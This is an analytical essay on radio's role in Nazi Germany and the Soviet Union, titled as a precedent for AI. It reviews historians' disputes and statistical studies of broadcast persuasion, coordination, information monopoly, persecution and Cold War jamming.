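# Radio, broadcast media and twentieth-century totalitarianism as a precedent for AI

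## The claim that radio made dictatorship possible

Regular radio broadcasting began in Germany in 1923. Ten years later the country was a dictatorship, and its leaders were praising radio as one of the causes of their success. Historians and politicians have linked radio to dictatorship ever since, and some writers now extend the argument to artificial intelligence. They reason that if one new medium helped Hitler and Stalin to rule, a more persuasive one might do more for the dictators of this century. Much of the case for radio's importance goes back to the testimony of one man, Joseph Goebbels, who became Hitler's minister of propaganda in March 1933.

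On 18 August 1933, Goebbels opened a radio exhibition in Berlin. In his speech there, *The Radio as the Eighth Great Power* (Goebbels, 1933), he said that the Nazis had needed both radio and the airplane, first to win power and then to govern as they did. People who quote the speech tend to leave out the airplane. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015), the main statistical work on the subject, ends its quotation at the word "radio".

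In *A Lesson From 1930s Germany*, an article for The Atlantic, the historian Heidi Tworek (2019) argues that people misread Goebbels's sentence. She says the airplane helped the Nazis take power and radio helped them keep it. When Hitler ran for president in 1932, he flew to several places a day to speak to crowds, and he benefited from Germans' admiration for aviation. Radio became central to the party only once he was chancellor. Her account is better as history than as an interpretation of Goebbels, who credited both the airplane and radio with helping the Nazis take power and keep it. He may also have counted the first months of 1933 as part of taking power. According to a 1934 radio handbook that Adena and colleagues cite, he credited radio with the Nazi victory in the March 1933 election, five weeks after Hitler entered office.

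### What a dictator could gain from broadcasting

Totalitarianism means one-party rule that seeks control of all public life, including all means of mass communication. The word comes from Fascist Italy, where Mussolini used it with approval. Brooker recounts in *Non Democratic Regimes* that political scientists took it up again in the 1950s to describe communist as well as fascist states. The best-known definition comes from Friedrich and Brzezinski's *Totalitarian dictatorship and autocracy* (1965). They regarded this form of rule as new to the twentieth century and dependent on modern technology, and listed six traits: an all-embracing ideology, a single mass party usually under one man, terror by party or secret police, near-complete control of mass communication, similar control of weapons, and central direction of the economy.

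A communications monopoly is therefore part of the definition of "totalitarian", so observing that totalitarian states had one proves nothing about causes. The scholars who drew up such lists also had almost no empirical research on Nazi Germany to go on, and none on the Soviet Union, according to the media historian Ulrike Weckel in *Audiences of Nazism*.

The claim that radio "helped" a dictator can mean different things. The most familiar is persuasion, in which a listener hears a broadcast, comes to believe something new and acts on it. For example, someone who had meant to vote for the Social Democrats hears Hitler in February 1933 and votes for him in March.

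A broadcast can also change what people do without changing their opinions. On 1 April 1933 the Nazis used the radio to call for a boycott of Jewish businesses. A listener who already hated Jews learned from the announcement that the government was on his side, that his neighbours had heard the same call, and that he would not be punished for joining in. This is a coordination effect, in which people change their behaviour because a broadcast shows them what others will do or what will go unpunished.

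A state can also benefit from an information monopoly, control of every channel through which its people can get news, because of what it keeps them from hearing. The Nazis shut down the Communist and Social Democratic newspapers in 1933, and when war began in 1939 they made it a crime to listen to foreign stations. Even Germans who distrusted all official news had trouble finding out what the opposition thought or whether one existed.

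These mechanisms can operate together, even in a single speech, but they fail under different conditions. Persuasion depends heavily on what listeners already believed about the subject. Coordination works only if listeners take the broadcast as a reliable sign of what the state will do, whether or not they like it. A monopoly fails when people find another source, and many Germans did. Cheap German sets could pick up most of Europe's big stations, and until the war German radio guides printed foreign programmes with their frequencies. In polls that the American occupiers took in the last days of the war, about 51 per cent of respondents said they had listened to foreign radio. Weckel adds that this listening produced no political opposition inside Germany, so access to other news was evidently not enough by itself to loosen the regime's hold.

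### Who controlled German radio, and who could hear it

In 1923 and 1924 the German state postal company and private investors set up nine regional broadcasting companies. They broadcast concerts, plays, poetry, weather, sport, and local notices such as retail prices and police appeals for witnesses. The news agency Dradag gave five parties a quarter of an hour each before the election of May 1924, when radio had 16,000 subscribers, but candidates got no airtime before the December election, when there were more than 460,000 registered listeners. A 1926 regulation banned political content, and the stations carried no campaign material in the 1928 election. Hans Bredow, the official in charge of radio policy, hoped that education and entertainment would bring Germans together after the lost war. Tworek writes that he also feared political broadcasts would inflame an already feverish country.

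The government abandoned this neutrality in 1929. The Nazis and other right-wing parties had organised a referendum against the Young Plan, the new schedule for Germany's war reparations, and ministers went on the air to oppose the referendum. From then on, radio carried political news, lectures and speeches with a pro-government slant. The Nazis and the Communists remained off the air, while every other major party got airtime in the 1930 campaign. In the spring of 1932, when Hitler stood for president against the incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, only Hindenburg could use the radio.

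The one exception came before the election of July 1932, when the new chancellor, Franz von Papen, wanted closer ties with the Nazis and let them broadcast three times. His own government broadcast sixteen times. He had given up seeking closer ties by the autumn, and the Nazis had no airtime in the November campaign.

In the second half of 1932 the government also centralised the system by putting the regional companies under the Ministry of the Interior and requiring every station to carry a daily "Government Hour", in which ministers defended their policies in supposedly unpolitical talks. Bredow supported direct state supervision because he believed it would keep Weimar democracy from failing. Instead, it gave Hitler, whom Hindenburg appointed chancellor on 30 January 1933, a broadcasting system that his government could command from its first day. Bredow ended up in prison. Tworek bases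 a warning to present-day regulators on this effect of state supervision.

Hitler first gained access to the radio in 1933, and he spoke on it 16 times between 1 February and the election of 5 March. Nazi officials made 28 appearances during that campaign, compared with four in the entire previous decade, and they shut out every other party except their coalition partner, the German National People's Party. On 4 March all German stations carried Hitler's last campaign speech live from Königsberg, and the party newspaper encouraged members who owned a radio to point it out of an open window. The Nazis did not gain full control of radio until the autumn.

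The vote shares and counts of radio appearances below come from Adena and colleagues, who listed political figures' broadcasts from 1923 onward.

| Parliamentary election | Nazi vote | Politics on the radio during the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 1928 | 2.6% | No campaign broadcasts |
| September 1930 | 18.3% | All major parties except the Nazis and Communists |
| July 1932 | 37.3% | 16 government appearances, 3 Nazi |
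| November 1932 | 33.1% | 17 government appearances, no Nazi |
| March 1933 | 43.9% | 28 Nazi appearances, 12 by their coalition partner |

Most Germans had no radio at home during any of these campaigns. Subscriptions grew from almost none in 1924 to nearly 5 million at the end of 1933, in a population of 65 million. Adena and colleagues put ownership at a third of households in 1934 and 65 per cent in 1938. Weckel, who thinks the older literature exaggerated radio's reach, reports a slower rise, from 25.4 per cent in 1933 to 57.1 per cent in 1939 and 65.1 per cent only in 1941. Household figures understate the audience somewhat, since several people usually shared a set and group listening was already popular in the 1920s. But listeners were concentrated in and around the big cities, where the signal was strong and homes had electricity.

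The *Volksempfänger*, or people's receiver, was supposed to change this. It was the cheap set that Goebbels was promoting at the exhibition in August 1933, and he wanted to double the number of listeners. The least expensive version cost 76 Reichsmarks, which German History Intersections' *Radio*, a page on the set's launch, describes as a considerable sum for poorer households. Listeners also paid a monthly fee of 2 marks, about four hours' pay for an unskilled worker. Almost 1.5 million sets sold in the first two years, and then sales fell. Most owners were white-collar workers. Sales rose again with a still cheaper model in 1938, but the regime never came near its goal of a radio in every home. In the early 1940s, radios were more common in Sweden, and far more common in the United States, than in Germany. Both countries remained democracies, so widespread radio ownership evidently did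 not have to lead to dictatorship.

These dates refute the strongest version of Goebbels's claim. The Nazi vote grew fourteenfold between 1928 and July 1932 while the party was almost inaudible on the radio, so Nazi broadcasting cannot explain the gains of 1930 and 1932. Radio carried the government's case against the extremists during those years, and Adena and colleagues estimate that this held the Nazi vote down. Radio did not make Hitler chancellor either. His party had just lost ground in the November election, and he owed the post to negotiations between Hindenburg and Papen that were meant to constrain him. The people's receiver went on sale after the last election in which Germans had any real choice.

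The claim could still apply to the Nazis' gain of nearly eleven points between November 1932 and March 1933, and to everything the regime did afterwards. Radio might well have been one of many causes of the March result. After the Reichstag fire in February, a decree suspended most civil liberties. The police arrested Communist leaders, and Nazis attacked Social Democratic meetings. The Nazis also aimed their campaign mainly at poor and uneducated workers, who were the least likely to own a radio.

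### The historians' dispute

Historians have long disagreed about how much Nazi propaganda achieved. Adena and colleagues name William Shirer (1960) and Keith Somerville (2012) among those whose case studies support Goebbels's view of its importance. They contrast these with Clemens Zimmermann (2006), who thought propaganda added little to the other forces that brought the Nazis to power. Zimmermann argued that Goebbels had insisted so often on the power of his own work that later historians believed him and came to treat the media chiefly as a system of persuasion.

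Weckel makes the same complaint at greater length. For roughly three decades after the war, historians studied Nazi propaganda mostly through the men who ran it, and Goebbels left them a great many quotable remarks. He had good reason to exaggerate, since he craved Hitler's approval and wanted posterity to think him a genius. Some of his most quoted lines were meant to flatter a particular audience. He was addressing broadcasters when he called radio the most important instrument for influencing the masses, and he made the claim of August 1933 in a speech launching a sales campaign for radio sets.

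Like Goebbels, Albert Speer had an interest in claiming that radio was powerful. Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, told the Nuremberg court in 1946 that through radio and loudspeaker "eighty million people were deprived of independent thought". He was a defendant, and the claim implied that the nation bore little guilt. Weckel notes that this argument suited many Germans for some time afterwards.

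The sceptics also have a point about inference. In November 1933, after eight months of controlled media, the Nazis took 92 per cent of the vote. But they were the only party on the ballot, and those months had also brought the end of every other party and the arrest of many opponents, so the result alone does not show how much the media persuaded voters. David Welch (2004), in *Nazi Propaganda and the Volksgemeinschaft*, a study of how workers and young people received the regime's message of national unity, criticises historians for assuming that propaganda must have worked because there was so much of it. He still thinks it helped the Nazis win support and later keep the public acquiescent, mostly by confirming what people already believed, while coercion restrained those it did not reach.

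Ian Kershaw had reached a similar position in 1983 by considering the themes of Nazi propaganda separately. He argued that propaganda succeeded where it built on common attitudes, as in the cult of Hitler and the hatred of the Marxist left, but failed almost completely when it tried to make Germans want another war. His view seems more plausible than either extreme, though Weckel points out that Kershaw's conclusions were not based on any research into what audiences read and heard.

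Personal testimony does not settle the question, because it can support either side. In November 1933 a nineteen-year-old gardener's apprentice, who had once sympathised with the left but already believed in Hitler, heard his radio speech to workers at a Berlin factory. She wrote in her diary that she had involuntarily joined in the crowd's shouts of "Heil Hitler". Victor Klemperer, a professor of Jewish descent, heard the same broadcast and noted a hoarse, overexcited voice that reminded him of a whining sect preacher. In 2015, Adena and colleagues became the first to systematically compare how Germans voted in places that radio reached and places that it did not.

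## What radio did to support for the Nazis

Comparing the Nazi vote in places with and without radio would be misleading, because radio audiences were mostly urban and the Nazis did better in the countryside for reasons unrelated to broadcasting. Adena and colleagues therefore studied how the vote changed between elections, using two shifts in radio's slant, towards the government in 1929 and towards the Nazis in 1933. If broadcasts influenced voters, Nazi gains in places with good reception should have been smaller than elsewhere in 1930 and larger than elsewhere in March 1933.

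### How the comparison works

The study covers about 950 districts, half of them with fewer than about 40,000 inhabitants. It had no direct measurements of reception, so it calculated signal strength with the Irregular Terrain Model, an engineering formula that uses a transmitter's location, frequency and power and the terrain between the transmitter and the district. The study then compared these predictions with district figures for radio subscriptions from April 1931, 1932 and 1933. A stronger signal brought in more subscribers only within a middle range, because below it reception was too poor and above it reception was already good. The study used this S-shaped curve to calculate each district's predicted subscription rate, the number of households per hundred expected to have a radio based on signal strength alone.

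The prediction has an advantage over the real subscription figures because people had much less choice about how well the signal reached their town than about whether to buy a radio. Those who bought one were richer and may also have had different politics.

The main equation is:

yᵢₜ = β₀ + β₁ (Slantₜ × Exposureᵢₜ) + β₂ Zᵢₜ + φᵢ + τₜ + εᵢₜ

Here y is the Nazi share of the vote in district i at election t. Slant is the political direction of the broadcasts, coded as 0 for 1928, −1 for the three elections of 1930 and 1932, and +1 for March 1933. Exposure is radio exposure, measured by signal strength or by the predicted subscription rate. φ absorbs permanent differences between districts, and τ absorbs whatever affected the whole country at a given election, such as the Depression. Z stands for other local characteristics, and ε for everything left unexplained. The important coefficient is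 β₁, and a positive value means that radio moved votes in the direction of its slant.

Once radio favoured the Nazis, the coefficient was positive, at 0.123. Where the predicted subscription rate was 8.2 points higher (one standard deviation of the actual rate across districts in 1932), the Nazi vote was about one point higher in this period. It had been about one point lower while radio favoured the government.

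This calculation treats the slant as equally strong in both periods because the authors' records of who spoke on the air were too crude to measure its strength. They therefore also estimated the two changes separately by relating the change in each district's Nazi vote to its radio exposure. For every extra predicted subscription per hundred households, the Nazis gained 0.217 points less between 1928 and 1930, and 0.128 points more between November 1932 and March 1933.

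### Transmitters and terror

Broadcasters put transmitters in or beside big cities to reach as many people as possible, so a strong signal might simply mean that a district was urban and better off. In mountainous countries, researchers can compare towns behind a hill with towns that have a clear signal path, but much of Germany is too flat for that. Adena and colleagues instead controlled for population, altitude, city status, distance to the nearest city of at least 50,000 people, and which of 35 electoral regions a district belonged to. They also controlled for religion, occupation, unemployment, property tax, the number of war veterans and welfare recipients, and how the district voted in 1924. Adding controls for the number of local newspapers, cinemas and speeches by Hitler hardly changed the results.

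The 1928 election serves as a check because radio was not yet political, so good reception should have had no effect on the Nazi vote. The paper found none. Of 120 such tests on elections between 1920 and 1928, ten gave a result significant at the 10 per cent level, compared with about twelve expected by chance.

A further check is more convincing. New transmitters went up throughout these years, perhaps in places that were already turning towards or away from the Nazis. The authors therefore repeated the analysis with each district's signal held at its 1928 level. Districts with stronger signals still moved against the Nazis in 1930 and towards them in 1933, a reversal that a fixed difference between city and country could not easily produce.

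The terror of early 1933, which began within weeks of the change in radio's slant, might explain radio's apparent effect on the Nazi vote that March. The equation removes any effect that terror had on the country as a whole, but not the effect of heavier terror in places with good reception, and the study had no local measure of violence. Intimidated opponents may have stayed at home, which would have raised the Nazi share without winning the party any votes. The turnout figures give little support to this idea, since radio had only a small, unreliable and positive effect on turnout in March 1933. But some people may have voted for the Nazis out of fear, and they could have learned of the danger from broadcasts. The 1933 result is therefore weaker evidence than the 1930 result that radio changed anyone's opinions.

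### How many votes radio moved

The paper converts these effects into national totals by estimating how Germany would have voted without radio. In September 1930 the predicted subscription rate in the average district was 18.76 per cent. Multiplying this by 0.217 gives 4.1 percentage points, so without radio the Nazis would have won about 22.3 per cent of the vote instead of 18.2. That is close to the 24.5 per cent won by the Social Democrats, the largest party. In March 1933 the average predicted rate was 22.83 per cent. Multiplying this by 0.128 gives 2.9 percentage points, so without radio the Nazis would have won 41.0 per cent instead of 43.9.

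That would be about a quarter of the party's gain between November and March, after only five weeks of Nazi broadcasting. Without those votes, the Nazis would still have been by far the largest party, and Hitler was already chancellor.

The 1933 estimate is imprecise. It is significant only at the 10 per cent level, meaning that if radio had no effect, chance would still produce an estimate at least this far from zero up to one time in ten. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 6 points, compared with about 1.5 to 6.7 points for 1930. The 1933 result is significant at the 5 per cent level when the authors use raw signal strength instead of predicted subscriptions.

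Estimating what would have happened with no radio at all also requires more assumptions than estimating the coefficient. The coefficient compares districts that had more radio with districts that had less, and even the district with the fewest subscriptions in 1931 had 4.46 per hundred households. The calculation assumes that the effect stays the same size down to zero subscriptions, and that politicians without radio would not have made up for it with more rallies, posters and newspapers. It also leaves out any effect radio had on the country as a whole. For example, if people without radios read Hitler's broadcasts in newspapers, they count as unexposed, and the estimate is too low.

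Other votes from the democratic years fit the pattern, though less clearly. Ministers had opposed the 1929 referendum on the air, and an 8.2-point rise in the predicted subscription rate reduced support for it by 2 points. In the 1932 presidential election, radio seems to have helped Hindenburg and hurt Hitler, but only one of the four estimates was statistically significant.

### Persuasion rates

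Votes moved are a poor measure of how persuasive a broadcast was, because they depend on how many people heard it. Economists therefore calculate a persuasion rate: the share of an audience, among those not already acting as the message asks, whose behaviour the message changes. With one place where many people hear the message and another where few do, the formula is:

f = [(y₁ − y₂) / (e₁ − e₂)] × [1 / (1 − y₀)]

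In each place, e is the share of people who hear the message and y is the share who take the action it promotes. y₀ is the share who would have taken that action without any message.

Suppose two towns have 1,000 voters each, and 28 per cent of voters in each would support a party without radio. A broadcast then urges people to vote for the party. In the first town, it reaches 60 per cent of voters and the party gets 34 per cent of the vote. In the second, it reaches 20 per cent and the party gets 30 per cent. The 4-point difference in votes divided by the 40-point difference in audience is 0.10. Dividing that by 0.72, the share of voters who did not already support the party, gives a persuasion rate of about 14 per cent. In the first town, 432 of the 600 listeners did not already support the party, and the broadcast won over 60 of them.

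Adena and colleagues put the persuasion rate at 36.8 per cent for the 1930 broadcasts, which urged people to vote against the extremist parties, and at 9.8 per cent for the Nazi broadcasts of March 1933. The two rates have different denominators, so they do not show that the Weimar government was nearly four times as persuasive as Goebbels. The 1933 rate is a share of everyone who would not otherwise have voted Nazi, a clear majority, while the 1930 rate is a share of only those who would otherwise have voted for an extremist party. In the invented example, suppose the broadcast had told people *not* to vote for the party and had cost it exactly as many votes as it won before. The persuasion rate would then be 0.10 divided by 0.28, or 36 per cent, which is two and a half times the earlier rate for the same number of changed votes.

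A voter can also obey a negative message by staying at home, which is easier than switching to a new party. The 1933 campaign was also shorter than the 1930 one, and fewer of the voters it was aimed at owned radios. Both rates assume that four voters listened to each subscribed set, and a larger audience per set would lower them. With three to six listeners per set, according to the paper, the rates are comparable to those found by other researchers for modern media, such as 12 per cent for Fox News in the United States and 65 per cent for an independent Russian television channel that opposed the government party in 1999. German radio was thus about as persuasive as other media.

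Despite its name, the persuasion rate includes everyone whose behaviour changed for any reason, such as believing Hitler's speech or concluding from it that the Nazis had already won.

### Hitler's speeches in person

If Hitler's voice had been the main reason for his success, his public speeches should have won votes well before he could use the radio. *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) tested this with records of 455 public appearances between March 1927 and March 1933, which drew at least 4.5 million people. Hitler's staff chose the locations carefully, so Selb and Munzert first estimated how likely he was to visit each area, given its size, past voting, party organisation and distance from an airfield. They then compared how the Nazi vote changed in areas he visited and in similar areas he did not.

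Hitler's speeches had a negligible effect, except in the second round of the presidential election in April 1932, which followed an unusually short, intense and one-sided campaign. Older studies had mixed results. One found that local Nazi meetings in Hesse were associated with gains in votes, while another found no difference between Bavarian towns that Hitler visited and those he did not.

This makes it harder to believe that hearing Hitler was enough to make Germans follow him. It is still consistent with the radio results, because people chose to attend Nazi rallies and many must have already supported the party, while someone who had bought a radio for concerts and sport might hear Hitler without seeking him out. By March 1933 he was also speaking as chancellor, with almost every rival off the air. That campaign may have worked more because it was one-sided than because he was a skilled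 speaker, which would also fit the exception of April 1932.

Selb and Munzert could have missed some effects of Hitler's speeches. They excluded neighbouring areas from the comparison in case people there had travelled to hear him or heard about the speech from friends, but newspapers could have carried a speech much further. Where a visit was associated with a higher Nazi vote, violence against opponents could have been the cause.

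### Radio under the dictatorship

After March 1933, election results no longer measured support, so Adena and colleagues looked at other behaviour, starting with party membership. In 1932 radio exposure had no clear relationship with the number of people joining the Nazi party, but between February and May 1933 more people joined where reception was better. The working-paper version attributes 58 per cent of the new members to radio. Its coefficient seems to support a figure of roughly 37 per cent, since it implies that the average district gained about 59 per cent more members than it would have without radio. Joining a party that had just taken over the state is also weak evidence of belief, because a broadcast could have shown listeners that membership was now to their advantage.

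For the later 1930s, the authors measured how actively people in nearly 1,400 towns and cities took part in persecuting Jews. One measure was the number of Jews deported before 1942. From 1942 deportation was a systematic national policy, but earlier it depended more on local hostility, and most Gestapo cases against Jews began with a denunciation by non-Jewish locals. Another measure was the number of antisemitic letters that residents sent to *Der Stürmer*, a Nazi newspaper, between 1935 and 1938.

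A radio signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with 21 per cent more deportations and 22 per cent more letters. The averages per city were 11.7 people deported and 1.76 letters. The study found no clear effect on attacks on synagogues during the pogrom of November 1938. Party officials had organised that violence, so it depended less on what ordinary listeners thought or did.

### Where propaganda backfired

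The effects behind these averages differed greatly between cities. The study used pogroms during the Black Death to measure predisposition, meaning what listeners believed about the subject of a message before they heard it. In 1348–1350, people in many German towns blamed the plague on Jews and murdered them, while other towns with a Jewish community had no pogrom. Earlier research by Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth had linked these pogroms to antisemitism in the same towns six centuries later.

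In cities that had a Jewish community at the time of the plague but no pogrom, Nazi radio had the opposite of its intended effect. A signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with 28 per cent fewer deportations and 45 per cent fewer letters to *Der Stürmer*. The paper suggests that listeners who knew the claims about Jews to be false came to think worse of the regime that made them. They might then have been less willing to cooperate with it, and some might have hidden Jews.

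In cities with a medieval pogrom, radio had the intended effect. The working paper describes this effect as 2.6 to 3.8 times larger than in the average city, but that figure compares the average with the gap between these cities and the historically tolerant ones. Adding the coefficients gives an increase of around 15 per cent in both deportations and letters, no larger than the average for all cities. The striking result is therefore the decline in the historically tolerant cities.

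The paper uses this decline to distinguish persuasion from coordination. If broadcasts only showed antisemites that they could denounce their neighbours without punishment, they should have encouraged antisemites everywhere. In a tolerant town, where there may be few antisemites, the effect might be close to zero, but it should not be negative. The decline suggests that some listeners changed their minds, in this case against the regime. The argument is good, but it proves only that coordination was not the sole effect. In the cities where radio increased denunciations, it may have worked mostly by showing people that they would not be punished.

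The evidence for backfire is also narrower than the evidence that predisposition matters. It comes from about 300 cities, and the decline in deportations is significant only at the 10 per cent level, although the decline in letters is much clearer. With predisposition measured by the vote for a far-right party in 1924, radio again had more effect where that vote was high. Its effect on deportations was 2.1 times as large where the vote was one standard deviation above the average. Where the vote was low, radio had roughly no effect, and there was no sign of backfire. The researchers reply that a town without far-right voters in 1924 could still have been antisemitic.

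This part of the radio study uses medieval pogroms as an indirect measure of what people believed in 1937, and errors in the medieval records could put a town in the wrong group. *Persistence and Historical Evidence* (2024) re-examines the study's records of pogroms, deportations and letters, including which towns had a Jewish community when the plague arrived. Nobody seems to have published a reanalysis of the radio results themselves.

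Some evidence that propaganda backfired comes from the war years. *Bombs, Broadcasts, and Betrayal at the Home Front*, a set of preliminary slides by Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2016), examines 640 treason cases with almost 2,000 defendants from 1943 to 1945. The charges included defeatism and deliberately slow work. More cases came from places with better reception of the BBC's German service, which Germans could be imprisoned or executed for listening to. More surprisingly, more cases also came from places with better reception of *German* radio, and this relationship was strongest where the Nazi vote had been low in 1933. This fits the idea that propaganda alienated people who already disliked the regime.

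Treason cases are an imperfect measure of resistance, because they also depend on informers and on how zealous the police were. The relationship with the BBC is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The slides report that bombing increased resistance, but they are inconsistent about where it did so most. According to the summary, the effect was larger where German radio was strong and the BBC weak, but the table of results shows the reverse. The evidence on wartime radio is therefore much weaker than the evidence on the elections of 1930 and 1933.

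## Soviet control of radio and the foreign stations it could not silence

Germans could listen to the BBC during the war because the Nazis had encouraged them to buy radios with a tuning dial. Most Soviet listeners in the 1930s had only a wired loudspeaker that played a single station. The Soviet state therefore came much closer than Nazi Germany to an information monopoly.

Such a monopoly can help a dictator even when his propaganda persuades nobody, but it is much harder to achieve than persuasion. A government can persuade people with one popular station, but to hold a monopoly it must control the press, every domestic station, the receivers in people's homes and the signals from abroad. Even then, people can still pass information to each other in conversation.

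### From the studio to the loudspeaker

In the Soviet wired radio system, an announcer in Moscow or another broadcasting centre read a script that officials had approved, and a transmitter sent the programme across the country. A local relay exchange received it and passed it down wires to dozens, hundreds or even thousands of loudspeakers. Listeners could switch the loudspeaker off, but they could not tune it to anything else. According to the political scientist Scott Gehlbach, in *Radio and Repression in Stalin's Soviet Union*, they could not turn it down either, so many families in communal apartments switched it off at night.

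The Soviet authorities began building these exchanges in 1925, as much because of poverty as for control. Few people could afford a radio, and an exchange let one receiver serve a whole neighbourhood. In Reviews in History, the reviewer of Stephen Lovell's history of Soviet radio calls the state's control over what people heard an incidental benefit of the wires. Radio also reached the many citizens who could barely read a newspaper.

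In *How Russia Learned to Listen*, Lovell (2011) shows how quickly wired radio grew around Nizhnii Novgorod, an industrial city east of Moscow. In October 1928 the city and its workers' settlements had only 343 listening points (loudspeakers wired to a relay network), compared with 4,667 radios for personal use. During the First Five-Year Plan, the number of listening points across the wider region rose from just over 4,500 in October 1929 to nearly 44,000 in October 1931, and the number of relay networks rose from 32 to 115. The average network grew from about 140 listening points to about 380.

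Even so, the region had only one listening point for every 35 families, and the poor Chuvash republic had one for every 79. Before the war people mostly listened together, in village reading rooms, workers' clubs, barracks and city squares. During one revolutionary festival in the 1920s, the Moscow trade unions claimed to have gathered more than 30,000 workers in clubs to hear speeches and opera. An observer noted that listeners stood for the Internationale. Anyone who stayed seated would have been visible to his workmates, unlike a German listening at home.

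### The price of control

Lovell's *Russia in the Microphone Age* (2015), a history of Soviet radio up to 1970, describes a dilemma that broadcasters never escaped. The party wanted radio to inspire people, which called for lively speakers, but a lively speaker might say the wrong thing, and the penalties for even minor errors were severe. Officials checked broadcasts for everything from bad grammar to political heresy. Around 1933 they also declared radio subordinate to print and the stage, which ended most of the experiments of the 1920s.

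Soviet broadcasters valued tape recording because it let them cut out spontaneous remarks, whereas broadcasters in other countries adopted it for convenience. Lovell points out that this made radio safer for its staff as well as for the regime. Producers of children's and literary programmes no longer had to fear so constantly for their careers or their lives, and he calls the period from the early 1940s to the mid-1950s a golden age of Soviet radio.

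Overall, though, Lovell concludes that Soviet radio failed to realise "the dream of a mediated national community", whereas in Britain radio soon became part of everyday life and conversation. But Soviet radio raised morale during the war, and people who grew up after it remembered some programmes fondly, such as a children's series in which heroes of adventure novels met at night in a school library. Lovell himself writes that radio set the tone of public life for forty years, a claim his reviewer found hard to reconcile with the rest of the book.

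Lovell's evidence also comes mainly from Moscow, Leningrad and Nizhnii Novgorod. In a review of *Russia in the Microphone Age*, the historian Simo Mikkonen notes that newspapers often arrived late in Siberia and other remote areas, where people came to depend on radio. Lovell's verdict may be truer of the big cities than of the country as a whole.

### Radio and the Great Terror

Policemen and informers could learn whom to pursue from even dull broadcasts. In *Transmitting Terror*, Mehmood, Prokhorskoy and Voth (2026) compared radio reception with political arrests in 717 Soviet counties between 1920 and 1940. The long-wave signals that fed the local exchanges travel along the ground, which conducts them better in some places than in others. Soviet planners assumed one average conductivity for the whole country, so some counties had better reception than others for reasons unrelated to politics.

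The paper reports that a signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with about 40 per cent more arrests, and that the share of those arrested who were executed was 20 per cent higher. In 1937 the Siberian county of Kanskii, where reception was good, had 254 recorded cases of repression. Neighbouring Krasnoyarskii, with about the same population and a much weaker signal, had 64. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the main coefficient printed in the paper implies only about 3.5 per cent more arrests.

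The increase was largest far from Moscow and Leningrad and small near labour camps, where the central government was already present. Radio may have persuaded more people to denounce their neighbours, or it may have kept local officials informed of the latest categories of enemy. The study cannot separate these explanations, but the second fits its finding that secret police officers were more likely to be arrested or demoted where reception was good. After Stalin's death, reviewers also cleared more of the victims in these places. Mehmood and colleagues take this as a sign that radio led the police to arrest more innocent people, though Gehlbach doubts that those later cleared were any less "guilty" than the rest.

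### Shortwave and jamming

After the war, more Soviet citizens acquired ordinary radios, many of which could receive shortwave. Shortwave signals bounce off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, and can travel thousands of kilometres, so they could carry broadcasts from Moscow to Siberia but also from western Europe to Moscow. *Stealing the Monopoly of Knowledge* (Mikkonen, 2010) cites a 1960 report to the party's Central Committee, according to which 50 to 60 stations were broadcasting to the Soviet Union on shortwave. About 85 per cent of the country's shortwave sets were in its European part, where shortwave broadcasts were often foreign.

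The largest Western stations were Voice of America, the BBC, West Germany's Deutsche Welle and Radio Liberty. Voice of America mixed news with music and programmes about American life. The United States set up Radio Liberty in 1953 to promote the collapse of the Soviet government and staffed it with émigrés who talked mostly about events inside the Soviet Union.

The Soviet authorities responded with jamming, transmitting noise on a foreign station's frequency so that nobody could hear it. They jammed Voice of America and the BBC from 1948 to 1987, with breaks from 1963 to 1968 and from 1973 to 1980, when relations with the West were better. They jammed Radio Liberty without interruption from its first day on the air until 22 November 1988. At the height of the Cold War, jamming cost considerably more than the Western broadcasts themselves, according to *Discovering the Hidden Listener* (Parta,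 2007), a study of the foreign stations' audiences.

Jamming also interfered with Soviet radio. Radio Liberty deliberately used frequencies close to those of Radio Moscow, so a careless jamming operator could drown out Soviet broadcasts. To save resources, the authorities concentrated their jamming on political programmes in Soviet languages and usually did not jam music or the BBC's English service. They also concentrated on big cities, with limited success. When the KGB tested reception in the summer of 1958, it could pick up Voice of America and Radio Liberty at certain times of day in outlying districts of Moscow, 6 and 11 miles from the Kremlin. One party member, a wounded war veteran, said he drove 35 miles to his country cottage every other day to hear the foreign news.

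Listeners passed on what they heard, so the news reached people who never tuned in. Party officials were among the keenest listeners, since they too needed to know what was happening. Sometimes events proved the foreign stations right. For years Soviet media pretended that relations with China were good while Radio Liberty reported that they were breaking down. Many listeners dismissed these reports as Western propaganda until the split became obvious. Mikkonen argues that such cases gradually destroyed trust in the Soviet news.

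### How many people listened

Western researchers could not conduct surveys inside the Soviet Union, so they questioned Soviet citizens travelling abroad. In the 1950s and 1960s, Radio Liberty's interviewers struck up conversations in cafés and bars and wrote them down from memory. The method became more systematic in the 1970s, and between 1972 and 1990 independent institutes conducted more than 50,000 interviews for a research unit at Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. Parta directed audience research there, so the resulting figures are largely a broadcaster's estimates of its own audience.

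Travellers were more likely than other Soviet adults to be male, urban, educated, middle-aged and members of the Communist Party. The researchers used a computer model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to adjust for these differences. But as Parta acknowledges, they could not adjust for the state letting only people it considered loyal go abroad. Such people may have been reluctant to admit listening to Radio Liberty, which would make the audience estimates too low, but they may also have been unusually curious about the West, which would make the estimates too high.

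The main measure of audience size was weekly reach, the share of adults who heard a station at least once a week. Between 1978 and 1990, about 25 per cent of Soviet adults heard some Western station each week. Voice of America reached around 15 per cent until 1988, while the BBC and Radio Liberty each reached between 5 and 10 per cent. After jamming ended in November 1988, Radio Liberty's reach rose from 10 per cent to 15 or 16 per cent, or about 35 million people.

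Most of Radio Liberty's new listeners had previously listened to other Western stations, and the total audience for Western radio grew only slightly, so the increase was probably not the effect of lifting a monopoly. Jamming seems to have affected which stations people heard, and how often, more than whether they heard any. In a survey from the early 1980s, 51 per cent of listeners said they tuned in less often than they had when only Radio Liberty was jammed, before August 1980. Weekly reach had recovered by 1984, but people were still listening less often and hearing fewer programmes.

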